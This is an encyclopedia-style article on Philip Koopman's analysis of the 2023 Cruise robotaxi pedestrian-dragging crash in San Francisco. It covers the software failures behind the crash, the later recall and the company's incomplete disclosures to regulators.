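# Philip Koopman's "Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash" and the 2023 Cruise pedestrian dragging

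## The October 2023 crash and the paper Koopman wrote about it

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car hit a woman in downtown San Francisco, and a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), then ran over her. The taxi stopped, then drove on with her underneath it. Journalists at Fortune (2024) described the crash as the most serious in Cruise's history. Within a month California had suspended the company's driverless permits, and by the end of the year Cruise had lost its chief executive and cut 24 percent of its staff. GM closed the business in December 2024. Before the closure, Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specializes in the safety of automated vehicles, wrote *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman (2024) reconstructed the event from the two investigation reports that Cruise had commissioned and drew safety lessons that the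 investigators had not been hired to look for.

The crash happened at about 9:29 p.m. near the corner of 5th and Market Streets. A Cruise car with nobody in it was waiting at a red light in the lane nearest the curb, and a Nissan with a human driver was waiting in the lane to its left. The light turned green and both cars started forward. A pedestrian then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side of the intersection, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her without braking and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which hit her, ran over her with a front wheel and stopped. Almost immediately it moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, stopping with a rear wheel on her legs. The Nissan's driver fled, and the police had made no arrest by the time Koopman wrote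 his paper. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Koopman accepts this outline, which comes from the investigation that Cruise (2024) made public, but he disputes how much weight Cruise put on the Nissan's role. When it released the investigation, Cruise wrote that its car had "unavoidably" struck the woman. The lawyers who led the inquiry wrote that the accident would not have happened but for the Nissan's driver, which Koopman calls "narrowly true". He argues that robotaxis will keep encountering problems that other people cause, and that their makers are responsible for how the cars respond.

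### Cruise before the crash

Cruise started in San Francisco in 2013. GM bought it in 2016 and owned about 79 percent of it at the time of the crash. The cars were adapted Chevrolet Bolts controlled by an automated driving system, which consists of the sensors, computers and software that drive a car without a human. Cruise had permission to operate them without a safety driver, a trained person in the car who can take over during testing.

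That left remote assistance from contractors at a center in Arizona, several hundred miles away. They could see a car's video and send it guidance, but they did not drive it or watch it continuously. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024) explains that they stepped in only when the car's software requested help, so their help depended on the software making that request at the right moment.

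Three agencies regulated Cruise. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decided whether a driverless car was fit for public roads. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licensed companies to carry passengers, but only if they already held the DMV's permit. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a federal agency, oversaw the safety of vehicle equipment. San Francisco had no power to license or limit the cars, although most of the arguments about them started on its streets.

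Cruise began charging for driverless rides in June 2022 under its first CPUC permit, which covered 30 cars on selected streets between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. On 10 August 2023 CPUC (2023) announced that Cruise and its competitor Waymo could charge fares at any time of day. Under CPUC's *Resolution TL-19145* (2023), Cruise could take paying passengers anywhere in the city, with no limit on fleet size. Koopman's magazine article simplifies this history by describing the August vote as Cruise's authorization to charge fares, although the paid night service was by then more than a year old.

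City agencies had fought the expansion for months. They told the CPUC that people had called 911 about 92 unplanned stops by driverless cars between late May and the end of 2022, most of them by Cruise cars. Cruise cars had blocked buses and light rail, delayed a fire department vehicle on its way to an emergency and run over a fire hose. Three days before the vote, Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues (2023) reported in *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* that Cruise and Waymo together had had almost 600 incidents since driverless operations began, and that the fire department had logged about 50 written reports of interference in 2023 alone. Within a week, Mission Local (2023) put the fire department's count at 55.

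The commissioners found these complaints worrying but too anecdotal to change the decision. They noted that Cruise had reported only five collisions under its paid driverless permit, none with injuries. They also rejected the city's calculation that Cruise cars had injury crashes much more often than human drivers, because it rested on six months of data and an estimated 790,000 miles. That objection was reasonable, but the city could hardly have produced a better estimate. As Nicholson and colleagues complained, neither company disclosed how often its cars stopped unexpectedly or got in the way of emergency crews. The CPUC conceded in the same resolution that its reporting rules might not give it enough information to spot emerging safety problems.

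A week after the vote, a Cruise car drove through a green light into the path of a fire truck with its lights and siren on, and the collision injured the car's passenger. According to Fortune's *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (2023), the DMV then limited Cruise to 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night while it investigated. Cruise stayed within the limit and kept planning launches in Los Angeles and other cities. So by October the company was under heavy pressure to get stopped cars out of traffic lanes quickly, with nobody aboard to intervene if one moved when it should have stayed put.

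### Koopman and the versions of his paper

Koopman had by then worked on automated-vehicle safety for more than 25 years, and had spent much of that time testing autonomous systems to find out how they fail. He originated UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products first issued in 2020. Underwriters Laboratories brought him in to lead its development, and a panel of outside stakeholders reviewed the text and voted on it. The standard is built around the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) presents this as a departure from traditional UL safety standards. A company that follows UL 4600 has to explain why its car is safe, so other people can look for flaws in its argument.

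Koopman also had settled views before the crash. In July 2023, about ten weeks earlier, he testified to a committee of the US House of Representatives and urged the federal government to hold companies to their own industry's safety standards and to make them be open about crash data (Koopman, 2023). His lessons from the Cruise case are consistent with those views, which is a reason to check them but not to dismiss them. He makes checking easy by giving page references to the source reports for most of his factual claims.

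Koopman published two main versions of the paper. The first appeared on 9 February 2024, about two weeks after Cruise released its investigation, as an additional paper of the Safety-Critical Systems Symposium. In its abstract, he promises lessons about technology, operating practice and the company's reaction, but does not say what they are. A revised version appeared in the proceedings of SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference held in Florence in September 2024. In that abstract, he names the failings, among them "overly aggressive post-collision automation choices that made a bad situation worse". He also wrote a shorter companion article on lessons from the mishap for a wider readership, which *IEEE Reliability Magazine* accepted. It omits the page references, but in it he explains that the facts, quotations and motives come from the commissioned investigation unless he indicates otherwise,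 and that the judgments about what went right or wrong are his own.

### Two commissioned reports

Koopman worked from published documents, without access to the car, its data or the people involved. Nearly everything he knew about the crash came from a single file containing two reports written for different purposes.

The longer one, at 109 pages, is the Quinn Emanuel report, named after the law firm that wrote it. Cruise and GM hired the firm on 25 October 2023, the day after the DMV suspended Cruise's permits, to establish what Cruise had known about the crash and what it had told officials. The lawyers collected more than 205,000 documents, including emails, texts and internal chat messages, and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They interviewed no regulators, so their account of meetings at which officials say Cruise withheld information from them rests mainly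 on the recollections of Cruise's people and on documents from the time.

The 86-page Exponent report, attached to the first, is an engineering firm's analysis of the technical causes. Exponent's staff inspected the car, questioned Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame. They too depended on Cruise for their material, and they wrote that time constraints kept them from evaluating every relevant aspect of the software. The public copy is heavily redacted to protect confidential business information. Some of the redactions hide important details, such as the direction in which the woman was walking when the Nissan hit her. Koopman suggests in the magazine article that she may have turned back toward the curb she came from, which would have taken her toward the Cruise car's lane.

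Both firms put Cruise's safety processes outside their scope. The lawyers left the subject to people with engineering expertise, and the engineers stated that a review of Cruise's "overall safety systems, culture, and technology" was beyond their investigation. So the public had one report on whether Cruise had been candid and another on why the car moved, but no examination of whether the company had been running its cars safely. Koopman set out to examine that question as far as the two reports allowed.

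Koopman mostly combines two existing timelines. Exponent's tracks the car in fractions of a second, and Quinn Emanuel's covers the company's messages and meetings that night. Koopman put both on one scale that starts when the Cruise car hit the woman, which shows connections that are easy to miss in the separate reports, such as the fact that remote assistance contractors were already connected to the car while it was still dragging her. The combined timeline is only as reliable as its sources, though. The account of what those contractors saw comes from notes that a Cruise employee took more than a week later, and Quinn Emanuel's lawyers never managed to interview the contractors themselves.

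### The vocabulary of the analysis

Exponent's engineers found no hardware failure and no software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman does not think this clears the car. He relies on the concept of functional insufficiency, a hazard that comes from the limits of a design even though no part has failed. For example, software that cannot recognize a person under the car can drag someone even when it runs exactly as written.

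The car dragged her during a pullover maneuver, an automatic move toward the road edge after a collision that its software had rated as less severe. Exponent's engineers call it an "outermost lane stop". The maneuver was meant to bring the car to a Minimal Risk Condition, the industry's name for a stable stopped state that a car is meant to reach after a problem. Koopman points out in a footnote that, despite the name, the risk in such a state need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that the engineering document that defines the term excludes safety from its scope.

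A vulnerable road user is a person on the road who is not inside a vehicle, such as a pedestrian or cyclist. Cruise's collision software applied the label to any object it had not classed as a motor vehicle or something similarly large, including objects it could not identify. A safety stand-down is a pause in operations after a serious event, while the company finds and corrects the causes. Cruise decided against one after the crash.

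### How far the sources can be trusted

Koopman tells readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible, since the company wanted to regain the trust of regulators and the public. In the magazine article, he adds that a law firm paid by Cruise would presumably settle any ambiguity in its client's favor. He still thinks the basic facts are accurate enough to learn from. He also assumes, "optimistically" in his word, that the redacted material doesn't contradict the rest.

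Following this advice means giving more credence to an admission in either report that hurts Cruise than to a finding that excuses it. Several of Koopman's strongest points rest on such admissions. For instance, Exponent's engineers conceded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

Omissions in the reports are harder to interpret. Koopman notes more than once that the reports don't mention some precaution, such as practice drills for crisis response. But the investigators had agreed not to examine Cruise's safety processes, so a precaution may be unmentioned only because nobody asked about it. Koopman acknowledges this problem on the question that matters most to a safety engineer, writing that he does not know whether Cruise had identified the danger of a crash like this one and accepted the risk, or had never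 been tracking it.

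## Why the robotaxi hit the pedestrian and then dragged her

The car's recorded data show what its software did in each fraction of a second. Koopman and Exponent's engineers, whose report Cruise published, both count time from the moment the Cruise car hit the woman. The table gives the main events on that scale, with negative numbers for the seconds before impact.

| Seconds from impact | Event | Cruise car's speed |
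|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan cross | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | 17.6 mph |
| −2.0 | The software loses its continuous track of her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
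| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts its pullover maneuver | up to 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | A wheel fault triggers a stop | slowing |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest | 0 |

### Before the impact

The car's lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, detected the woman 38 seconds before the impact. The software correctly classified her as a pedestrian and tracked her until after the Nissan hit her. When she stepped into the crosswalk, a machine-learning model that forecasts the movements of other road users predicted that she would leave the lane before the car arrived. The car therefore kept accelerating for the 2.6 seconds she was in front of it, more than doubling its speed.

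The forecast was correct, since she left the lane in time. Koopman still objects to relying on it, because accelerating toward someone leaves less time to react if she does something unexpected. She might, for example, have noticed the Nissan and run back the way she had come.

The software's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan crossed 4.8 seconds before impact. The software checked each path against the car's own route and found no conflict with either. According to Exponent, it did not account for a possible collision between the two. The car moved slightly to the right within its lane, possibly because the woman was standing in the next one, but it kept speeding up.

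The Nissan carried her on its hood and then its roof for 1.7 seconds. The software lost track of her during that time and afterward tracked her only intermittently. She landed face down ahead of the Cruise car, which was still accelerating. Half a second later the software commanded braking because something was in the road ahead, rather than because it had recognized a person. The brakes had slowed the car by only 0.5 mph when it hit her.

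Exponent's engineers counted the car's failure to anticipate that the pedestrian might end up in its lane as a contributing factor. Some Cruise staff thought it absurd to expect the software to track a pedestrian through such a crash, using the phrase "insane hypothetical". Koopman replies that a developer's sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. A later crash supports him. In August 2026, a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and sent him into a Waymo robotaxi in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). The cars were in different positions from those in San Francisco, but the danger was much the same.

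### Whether the car could have avoided her

Exponent's engineers judged that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. They assumed that a driver takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, which is longer in total than the 2.9 seconds between the two collisions. But they also calculated that the Cruise car would have missed her if its software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, a figure that accounts for the delay in the brakes. Braking slightly later than that would have made the impact less severe.

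That calculation is hard to reconcile with Exponent's summary, in which the engineers wrote that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. After the Nissan hit her, the software had 2.1 seconds to issue a brake command in time.

Koopman argues that the car could have stopped if it had responded immediately to the pedestrian's presence in its lane. This is only barely true, because she landed in the lane at the same 0.78-second mark, so the software would have had to recognize her and command the brakes with no delay. His argument is stronger when he treats the earlier events as warnings. A pedestrian stuck in a traffic lane and a collision a few feet away were both reasons to slow down.

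Koopman also complains that Exponent's engineers keep changing the standard they judge the car by. They treat it as a highly capable machine when it speeds toward a pedestrian relying on its own forecast, but as an immature one when it fails to foresee the Nissan's collision or loses track of her. When they ask whether it could have stopped, they compare it with a human driver, even though they calculated that a computer could have stopped. The complaint is fair, because a finding that a human would also have failed is a weak defense when robotaxi companies commonly promote their cars' superior sensors and fast reactions.

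Even the comparison with a human driver is less favorable to Cruise than Exponent's conclusion suggests. Distances are a better basis for it than times, because a braking car covers less ground each moment. Exponent's quickest driver needs 3.1 seconds to react and stop, slightly more than the 2.9 available. By this reference's own arithmetic, the Cruise car covered roughly 23 meters in those 2.9 seconds. A driver going 17.6 mph who took 2.0 seconds to react and 1.1 to brake would have stopped in about 20 meters, just short of the pedestrian. A driver who took 3.0 seconds to react would have needed about 28 meters and hit her before touching the brake.

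A driver would have had to react within about 2.4 seconds to stop in time, which is near the middle of Exponent's range of reaction times. An alert driver who saw the Nissan hit the pedestrian therefore had a reasonable chance of stopping. A driver who missed that moment, perhaps because of glare or the pillar beside the windshield, had no chance, because the pedestrian then landed less than a second ahead of the car.

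Koopman also argues that the car's acceleration was inconsistent with a section of the California Vehicle Code on pedestrians in crosswalks. The section requires an approaching driver to use due care and to "reduce the speed of the vehicle or take any other action" needed to keep the pedestrian safe. Koopman emphasizes the words about reducing speed, but the rest of the phrase gives Cruise a possible defense, since it allows actions other than slowing and the pedestrian did get clear of the lane. Elsewhere in the paper, he writes only that the car "potentially violated" the rule.

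Koopman's physical point is stronger than his legal one. If the car had stayed at 13.5 mph, its speed when she left its lane, it would have been about 13 meters from her when she landed instead of 6.5, again by this reference's own rough arithmetic. Exponent's engineers allow a driver 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to react to an expected hazard. At 13.5 mph, a driver that quick would have stopped in 9 to 12 meters. The car could therefore have avoided her by speeding up less beforehand, even if it couldn't predict that the Nissan would hit her.

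### From the first stop to the dragging

After the impact, the car braked hard, ran over the pedestrian with its left front wheel and stopped in less than two seconds. It then moved again because its software had located her incorrectly.

The front bumper had hit the pedestrian, but by then she was so low and so close that the car's body hid most of her from the lidar. Only a raised leg, bent up and out toward the next lane, was still in view. The collision software calculated the point of impact from the latest tracking data, which did not match her real position, and recorded a side impact. Cruise had programmed its cars to respond partly according to where the impact occurred, so the software triggered a pullover maneuver. If it had recorded a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed where it was.

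Exponent lists a second error, in the car's digital map, as a contributing factor. The car had already stopped where a pullover was supposed to end, in the outermost lane with only a bike lane between it and the curb. But the map mislabeled the edge of that lane, so the software rejected the location. With a correct map, the car might have stayed still despite the mistake about the side impact. Koopman does not consider this much of an excuse, because map errors are inevitable and a car has to remain safe when they occur.

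The car started moving again 0.05 seconds after stopping. Its systems recorded several signs that something was wrong. The anti-lock brakes had reacted when the wheel went over her, and at 3.8 seconds the traction control reacted because her body was resisting the car's movement. A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and did not classify or track them.

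The car stopped because it detected a fault in a part that was working. At 5.8 seconds, the left rear wheel's rotation had diverged enough from the others' to put the car into a degraded state, Cruise's term for operating with a detected malfunction. Luu, who published detailed notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, writes that the car's systems had diagnosed a failed wheel speed sensor.

The two main sources may both be correct about which wheel slipped, because they name different wheels at different times. Koopman writes that the left front wheel spun at 3.8 seconds, citing Exponent's graph of wheel speeds. Exponent's engineers name the left rear wheel only for the fault at 5.8 seconds, and they name no wheel for the earlier traction event. The evidence better supports the left rear wheel as the cause of the car's stop, and a camera image from 3.4 seconds shows the pedestrian's leg around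 that wheel.

The false alarm probably spared her worse injuries. According to Quinn Emanuel's lawyers, Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, reportedly said the next day that it was good the car had stopped after 20 feet. Cruise's programming allowed it to drive as much as 100 feet, or a whole block, to find somewhere to stop. Koopman adds that the car took another three seconds to come to its final stop, although Exponent's engineers describe the stop as "immediate." The delay fits the gradual slowing that Cruise had specified for one of its degraded states.

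### A wrong position or a forgotten person

Exponent and Koopman explain the dragging differently. Exponent's engineers attributed the harm to the software's error about the pedestrian's position. They found that its failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian made no difference after the collision, because the collision software treated unidentified objects as people anyway. Koopman stresses that the car behaved as if it had "forgotten" a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit a few feet away. An attentive human who lost sight of her would assume that she was still close by.

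Exponent's explanation identifies the failed step more precisely, but it also makes Cruise's design look worse. If the software treated the unknown object as a person, Cruise had built a car that could hit a presumed person with its side and drive away from the spot without human approval. Koopman calls this "a poor system-level safety approach", and correct classification would not have fixed it. A memory of the pedestrian would have helped only if Cruise had also programmed the car to stay stopped while her position was unknown.

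### Koopman's case against moving after a collision

The Cruise car had already stopped when it began a pullover maneuver to reach a Minimal Risk Condition, a phrase that Koopman calls "at best, a relative statement". Moving a stopped car from a traffic lane to the road edge lowers the risk that another vehicle will hit it, but it puts a person underneath in grave danger.

Koopman's central technical lesson is that a car should not move after a collision until the position of every vulnerable road user is unambiguous, including anyone who might be under the car. This rule is hard to meet because a car's sensors are weakest close to its body and underneath it. In practice, a car that has hit someone would often have to wait for a human to check.

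Koopman accepts that consequence and recommends a brief wait for remote assistance. The wait could have been short in this case, because the remote staff's connection opened within five seconds of the impact, and they could see and hear that the car had hit someone.

A rule like this would cause more of the blockages that San Francisco had complained about all summer. Koopman suspects, but doesn't know, that such criticism had pushed Cruise toward moving its cars quickly. Exponent's engineers reviewed Cruise's written reasons for its choice of pullover areas, but Cruise redacted that passage from the public copy. Koopman's conclusion doesn't depend on Cruise's motive, though. Cars that have just hit a person are a small fraction of stopped cars, so making them wait would add little to the city's traffic problems.

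His remaining technical lessons concern the seconds before the impact. He wants designers to treat a collision in the next lane as a danger in itself, since nobody can predict where the people and vehicles involved will end up. He also warns against assuming that good sensors and fast reactions make a car safer than a human driver. The Cruise car had both but failed at the harder tasks of interpreting the scene and predicting what might happen next.

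### The recall

Cruise recalled the collision detection software in all 950 of its driverless systems in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), dated 2 November. It described the defect as a risk that a car would pull over when it should stay still, for example after hitting a pedestrian low on the ground in its path. Cruise wrote that the car would have remained stationary on 2 October with the updated software.

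Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its fleet had driven just over five million miles when the crash happened. One crash is too few to prove the estimate wrong, but the tenfold range shows how uncertain Cruise was about the danger.

The recall dealt only with what happens after a collision. Cruise listed no change to the way its cars accelerate near pedestrians or respond to crashes in the next lane. NHTSA had opened a broader investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. It reviewed 1,113 reports of conflicts with pedestrians, of which five were collisions and three of those caused injuries. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) notes that the cars had taken avoiding action in all five. The agency closed the investigation in January 2025, citing the recall and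 the removal of Cruise's software from public roads. It made no finding on whether the cars had been cautious enough, so Koopman's criticisms of how the car drove before the impact got no official answer.

### What other operators have changed

The clearest later change came from Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon. On 8 May 2025, a person on an electric scooter ran into a stopped, empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco and fell beside it. The robotaxi began to move, then stopped without touching the rider, who had minor injuries from the collision. Zoox recalled the software in 270 vehicles. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) explained that a vehicle that was stopped or barely moving could lose track of a person lying right next to it and drive off. Carrier Management (2025) reported that the update improves the tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the vehicle from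 moving when someone is close.

This is close to Koopman's rule, although Zoox presented it as a response to its own crash and did not mention Cruise. Zoox also described a separate system that detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but did not say whether the vehicle waits for their answer before moving. Fixing Cruise's software did not remove the problem from the industry, since a Zoox robotaxi started to drive with an injured person on the ground beside it nineteen months after the San Francisco dragging.

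Waymo's recent crashes are harder to interpret. On 23 January 2026, one of its cars hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica at less than 6 mph. Waymo wrote in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the child stood up immediately and walked to the sidewalk. The car stayed stopped, then moved to the side of the road and waited there until police cleared it to leave. This would satisfy Koopman's rule if the car moved only after the child was safely out of the way, but Waymo did not specify who or what decided that it could move. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, NHTSA said its investigation would examine Waymo's "post-impact response".

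Staying still can also prolong an injury. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes a crash in Scottsdale, Arizona, in November 2025, in which a Waymo car stopped on the foot of a teenage passenger who was getting out. It stayed there until rescuers lifted it, and the passenger went to the hospital with moderate injuries. Waymo said the passenger had opened the door at 35 mph and tried to get out before the car had stopped. A human driver might have rolled off the foot at once, but a driver can get out and check which way to move the wheel. A car that cannot check this could easily roll further onto the person.

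## How Cruise handled the crash and what it told regulators

A robotaxi that waits for human advice after a collision depends on people noticing what happened and passing it on. On 2 October, the remote assistance contractors were connected almost at once. One of them later told a Cruise interviewer that the woman had landed on the hood and that "you could see and hear the bumps." More than six hours passed before Cruise's crisis team learned, from an engineer who had worked it out himself, that the car had dragged her.

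### The night of the crash

A bystander called 911 two minutes after the crash. By 9:37 p.m., emergency crews had reached the car and were asking the remote staff, over its voice link, to keep it still. Koopman found no indication that anyone at Cruise or its contractors had called emergency services or considered it. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because Quinn Emanuel's lawyers never managed to interview the remote staff. Koopman recommends that remote staff routinely alert emergency services as soon as they have any reason to suspect an injury, which makes sense whether or not anyone called that night.

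Cruise's incident team rated the crash "Sev-1", meaning minor, at 9:49 p.m. It raised the rating to "Sev-0", for major incidents with injuries, at 11:31 p.m. Cruise's support contractors had been at the scene for most of that time. One of them saw blood and pieces of skin on the road, two to three car lengths from where the car had finally stopped. Cruise told him to bring his phone in instead of posting his pictures in the usual chat channel, and he thought this was to protect the woman's privacy. The pictures reached the company's incident database at 2:23 a.m.

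Nobody has explained the first rating. In a footnote, Koopman traces it to remote assistance, because the lawyers wrote that remote staff had characterized the crash as a "minor collision". But that passage is about why the car pulled over, which the software had decided to do before the remote staff could see anything, so the phrase more likely describes the software's own assessment. Koopman's remedy, which covers both possibilities, is for companies to script the handover from remote staff to the crisis team, log it and flag any injury prominently. Cruise did not question its remote staff until an internal review on 10 October.

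Cruise had a playbook for major incidents, but at least one employee told the lawyers that staff had "aborted" it because it was "too manually intensive". The crisis team focused almost entirely on the press instead. Early news reports blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan, and Cruise had a 14-second video that showed the reports were incomplete. Correcting them was reasonable, but the team did this instead of asking what else had happened. One executive wrote to another that the company was "under siege". Koopman recommends rehearsing crisis responses, since people under pressure easily drop a procedure. He also suggests that a communications specialist with no stake in the company's story should coordinate what the company tells the public.

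The full 45-second video, which included the dragging, was ready at 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system notified nobody until it had processed the rest of the car's data, more than four hours later. Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, found out sooner by looking at data from the remote assistance center. At 3:45 a.m., he posted in the crisis team's channel that the car had stopped and then driven on for another one or two car lengths. When a colleague asked whether the pedestrian was under the car as it moved, Wood replied, "I believe so".

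Quinn Emanuel's lawyers found no conclusive evidence that any Cruise employee knew about the dragging on the night of 2 October. Koopman warns that statements about "employees" are easy to misread, because the remote staff were contractors. The man who photographed the blood was also a contractor, and he told the lawyers that he had some understanding of the dragging at the time.

### The decision to keep driving

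At 12:40 p.m. on 3 October, the engineering and safety teams told senior leaders that the car had dragged the woman. The teams asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a quick fix to help the cars detect people underneath them or outside the area right next to them. Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, refused because they thought the data did not justify a shutdown given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". Cruise disbanded the crisis team that evening.

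Koopman recommends a safety stand-down after any major event. He argues mainly that it would have given Cruise more credibility with regulators and softened the impression that it put growth first. A simpler argument is that Cruise ran driverless cars for about three more weeks with software that could drag someone again. The estimate in Cruise's recall report suggests that a repeat was unlikely in so short a time, but the company filed that report a month after the crash. On 3 October, its engineers had only just finished their first analysis. Vogt and West could not judge from a good average record how dangerous a newly discovered defect was, and with a standing rule they would not have had to guess.

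### What Cruise told each audience

Cruise began contacting officials about three hours after the crash, and Koopman counts this among the things it did well. By the time the meetings began, more than 100 employees had heard about the dragging. Cruise planned to play the full video, let it "speak for itself" and wait for questions.

| Audience | When | What Cruise provided | What it disclosed about the dragging |
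|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 2–3 October | A 21-second clip that stopped before the dragging | Nothing |
| Mayor's office | 3 October, morning | Full video, with connection trouble | Not mentioned |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 10:30 a.m. | Full video attempted, with connection trouble; file uploaded at 1:40 p.m. | Not mentioned, but visible in the file |
| DMV and highway patrol | 3 October, 11:30 a.m. | Full video attempted, according to most Cruise attendees; the DMV disagrees | Not mentioned |
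| CPUC | 3 October, about 12:30 p.m. | A phone call; accounts conflict on whether Cruise offered the video | Not mentioned |
| NHTSA | 3 October, 2:37 p.m. | 1-day written report | Omitted |
| City police, fire and transport officials | 3 October, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times without trouble | Officials saw it and asked; Cruise confirmed it |
| NHTSA | 11 October | 10-day written report | Omitted |
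| NHTSA | 3 November | 30-day written report | Included |

Cruise treated the press worst. It made its video clip for journalists at 10:04 p.m. on the night of the crash, when its managers apparently did not know about the dragging. Wood made a separate 12-second clip at 3:21 a.m. for meetings with officials, but the lawyers concluded that nobody used it in those meetings. At 6:45 the next morning, senior leaders discussed the dragging and chose not to correct the company's public statement. The head of communications later wrote that Cruise had "no obligation to share anything with the press".

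Staff kept showing the clip into the afternoon. They also kept telling reporters that the car had come to "a complete stop immediately" after hitting the pedestrian, though it had stopped for only a twentieth of a second before moving again. On 5 October, a Forbes reporter asked Cruise about the dragging. Cruise did not answer, and Forbes published the story the next day.

Cruise's team had prepared to discuss the dragging at the NHTSA meeting. According to notes from the preparatory call, the deputy general counsel considered it the "biggest issue candidly" and expected to have to explain it. During the meeting, the video kept freezing on Wood's home connection. He paused it at the impact to take questions and never restarted it. None of the six Cruise employees present told the regulators what they had missed. Afterward, a Cruise lawyer wrote to a colleague that the video had cut out before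 the car moved again and that NHTSA would probably have questions once it received the file.

It is harder to establish what the DMV saw. Its officials say the footage ended when the car first stopped. One Cruise attendee agrees, the others who remember say Wood played the full video, and a forensic check of his computer was inconclusive. At the city meeting, officials watched the video without interruptions, noticed the second movement and asked about it. Two Cruise employees were seeing the full video for the first time, and one compared the moment to a "jolt of lightning". The DMV's officials therefore probably did not see that part, whichever file Wood played, although some Cruise employees thought the DMV's officials had looked away in shock.

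Jose Alvarado, a Cruise manager, told the CPUC about the crash by phone, and nobody disputes that he left out the dragging. He says that he offered to show the video and that the CPUC's analyst declined. The analyst denied under oath that he had offered it, in the *Declaration of Ashlyn Kong in Support of Order to Show Cause*. One of Alvarado's superiors wrote in an internal comment on 10 October that "we offered", which gives Cruise's position some support. A second CPUC analyst, Dilgassa (2023), also swore that Cruise made no offer, but dealt with the company only through a later written request, so this testimony cannot settle what Alvarado said on the phone.

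### The dispute over intent

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward officials. They said the response had no "captain of the ship". More than 200 people passed through the online crisis room, and different employees attended each meeting with officials. The chief legal officer said he had met with the DMV without knowing about the dragging. The lawyers recommended that Cruise create a small permanent team to deal with regulators and have a senior engineer and a regulatory lawyer sign off on every crash report.

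The lawyers' best evidence against deliberate deception is that Cruise uploaded the full video to NHTSA 57 minutes before it filed the 1-day report that omitted the dragging. Sending the video would have made little sense if Cruise meant to hide what it showed. The lawyers also thought it implausible that Cruise would give NHTSA the video while trying to conceal it from the DMV. This argument is weaker, because NHTSA had asked for the video twice that morning. When the DMV asked for footage a week later, Cruise first prepared a different recording without the camera angles that showed the impact and the dragging most clearly. It uploaded the full video only after DMV officials objected. Cruise handed over evidence when regulators insisted and otherwise volunteered little, which suggests a habit more than a plan to deceive them.

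Koopman was blunter in public at first. On 25 January 2024, the day Cruise released the investigation, he wrote in *Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Incident Report* that the open question was "the scope and intent of the cover-up". Four days later, in *The Exponent Report on the Cruise Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he described "what amounts to an attempted cover-up by Cruise senior management". He found it remarkable that the connection had failed only for regulators. But the connection trouble was probably real, because it also affected the mayor's office, which does not regulate robotaxis, and Wood apologized to a colleague for "bandwidth issues" as soon as the DMV meeting ended.

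It does not explain why nobody followed up. Two interviewees gave secondhand accounts of a Cruise participant who was relieved that the DMV had not noticed the dragging. One recalled the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers replied that relief afterward "does not establish intent to deceive in the first instance". That is fair about the meeting itself, but anyone who believed that a regulator had missed the most serious fact of the crash, and then kept quiet, chose not to correct the mistake.

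Koopman is more guarded in his paper. He writes that Cruise "under-disclosed" the dragging, sets aside the question of intentions and presents the DMV's complaint as a claim. But he opens his lessons with the saying that "the cover-up is always worse". He recommends that when a company learns that others have wrong or incomplete information, it should tell them at once that a revision is coming, then disclose everything it knows as soon as it can.

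Quinn Emanuel's lawyers emphasized that Cruise had left its NHTSA reports to a paralegal with little oversight. Koopman's most damaging point is that the deputy general counsel and the communications director approved the paralegal's draft of the 1-day report, in messages reproduced in the same investigation. That same morning, the deputy general counsel had called the dragging the biggest issue. Reviewers also read the draft closely enough to change its wording, so that the Nissan was "deflecting" the pedestrian rather than "launching" her. The paralegal's role better explains the 10-day report. He said he did not know about the dragging, and he filed that report without anyone's review after misreading a colleague's reply as confirmation that there was nothing to add.

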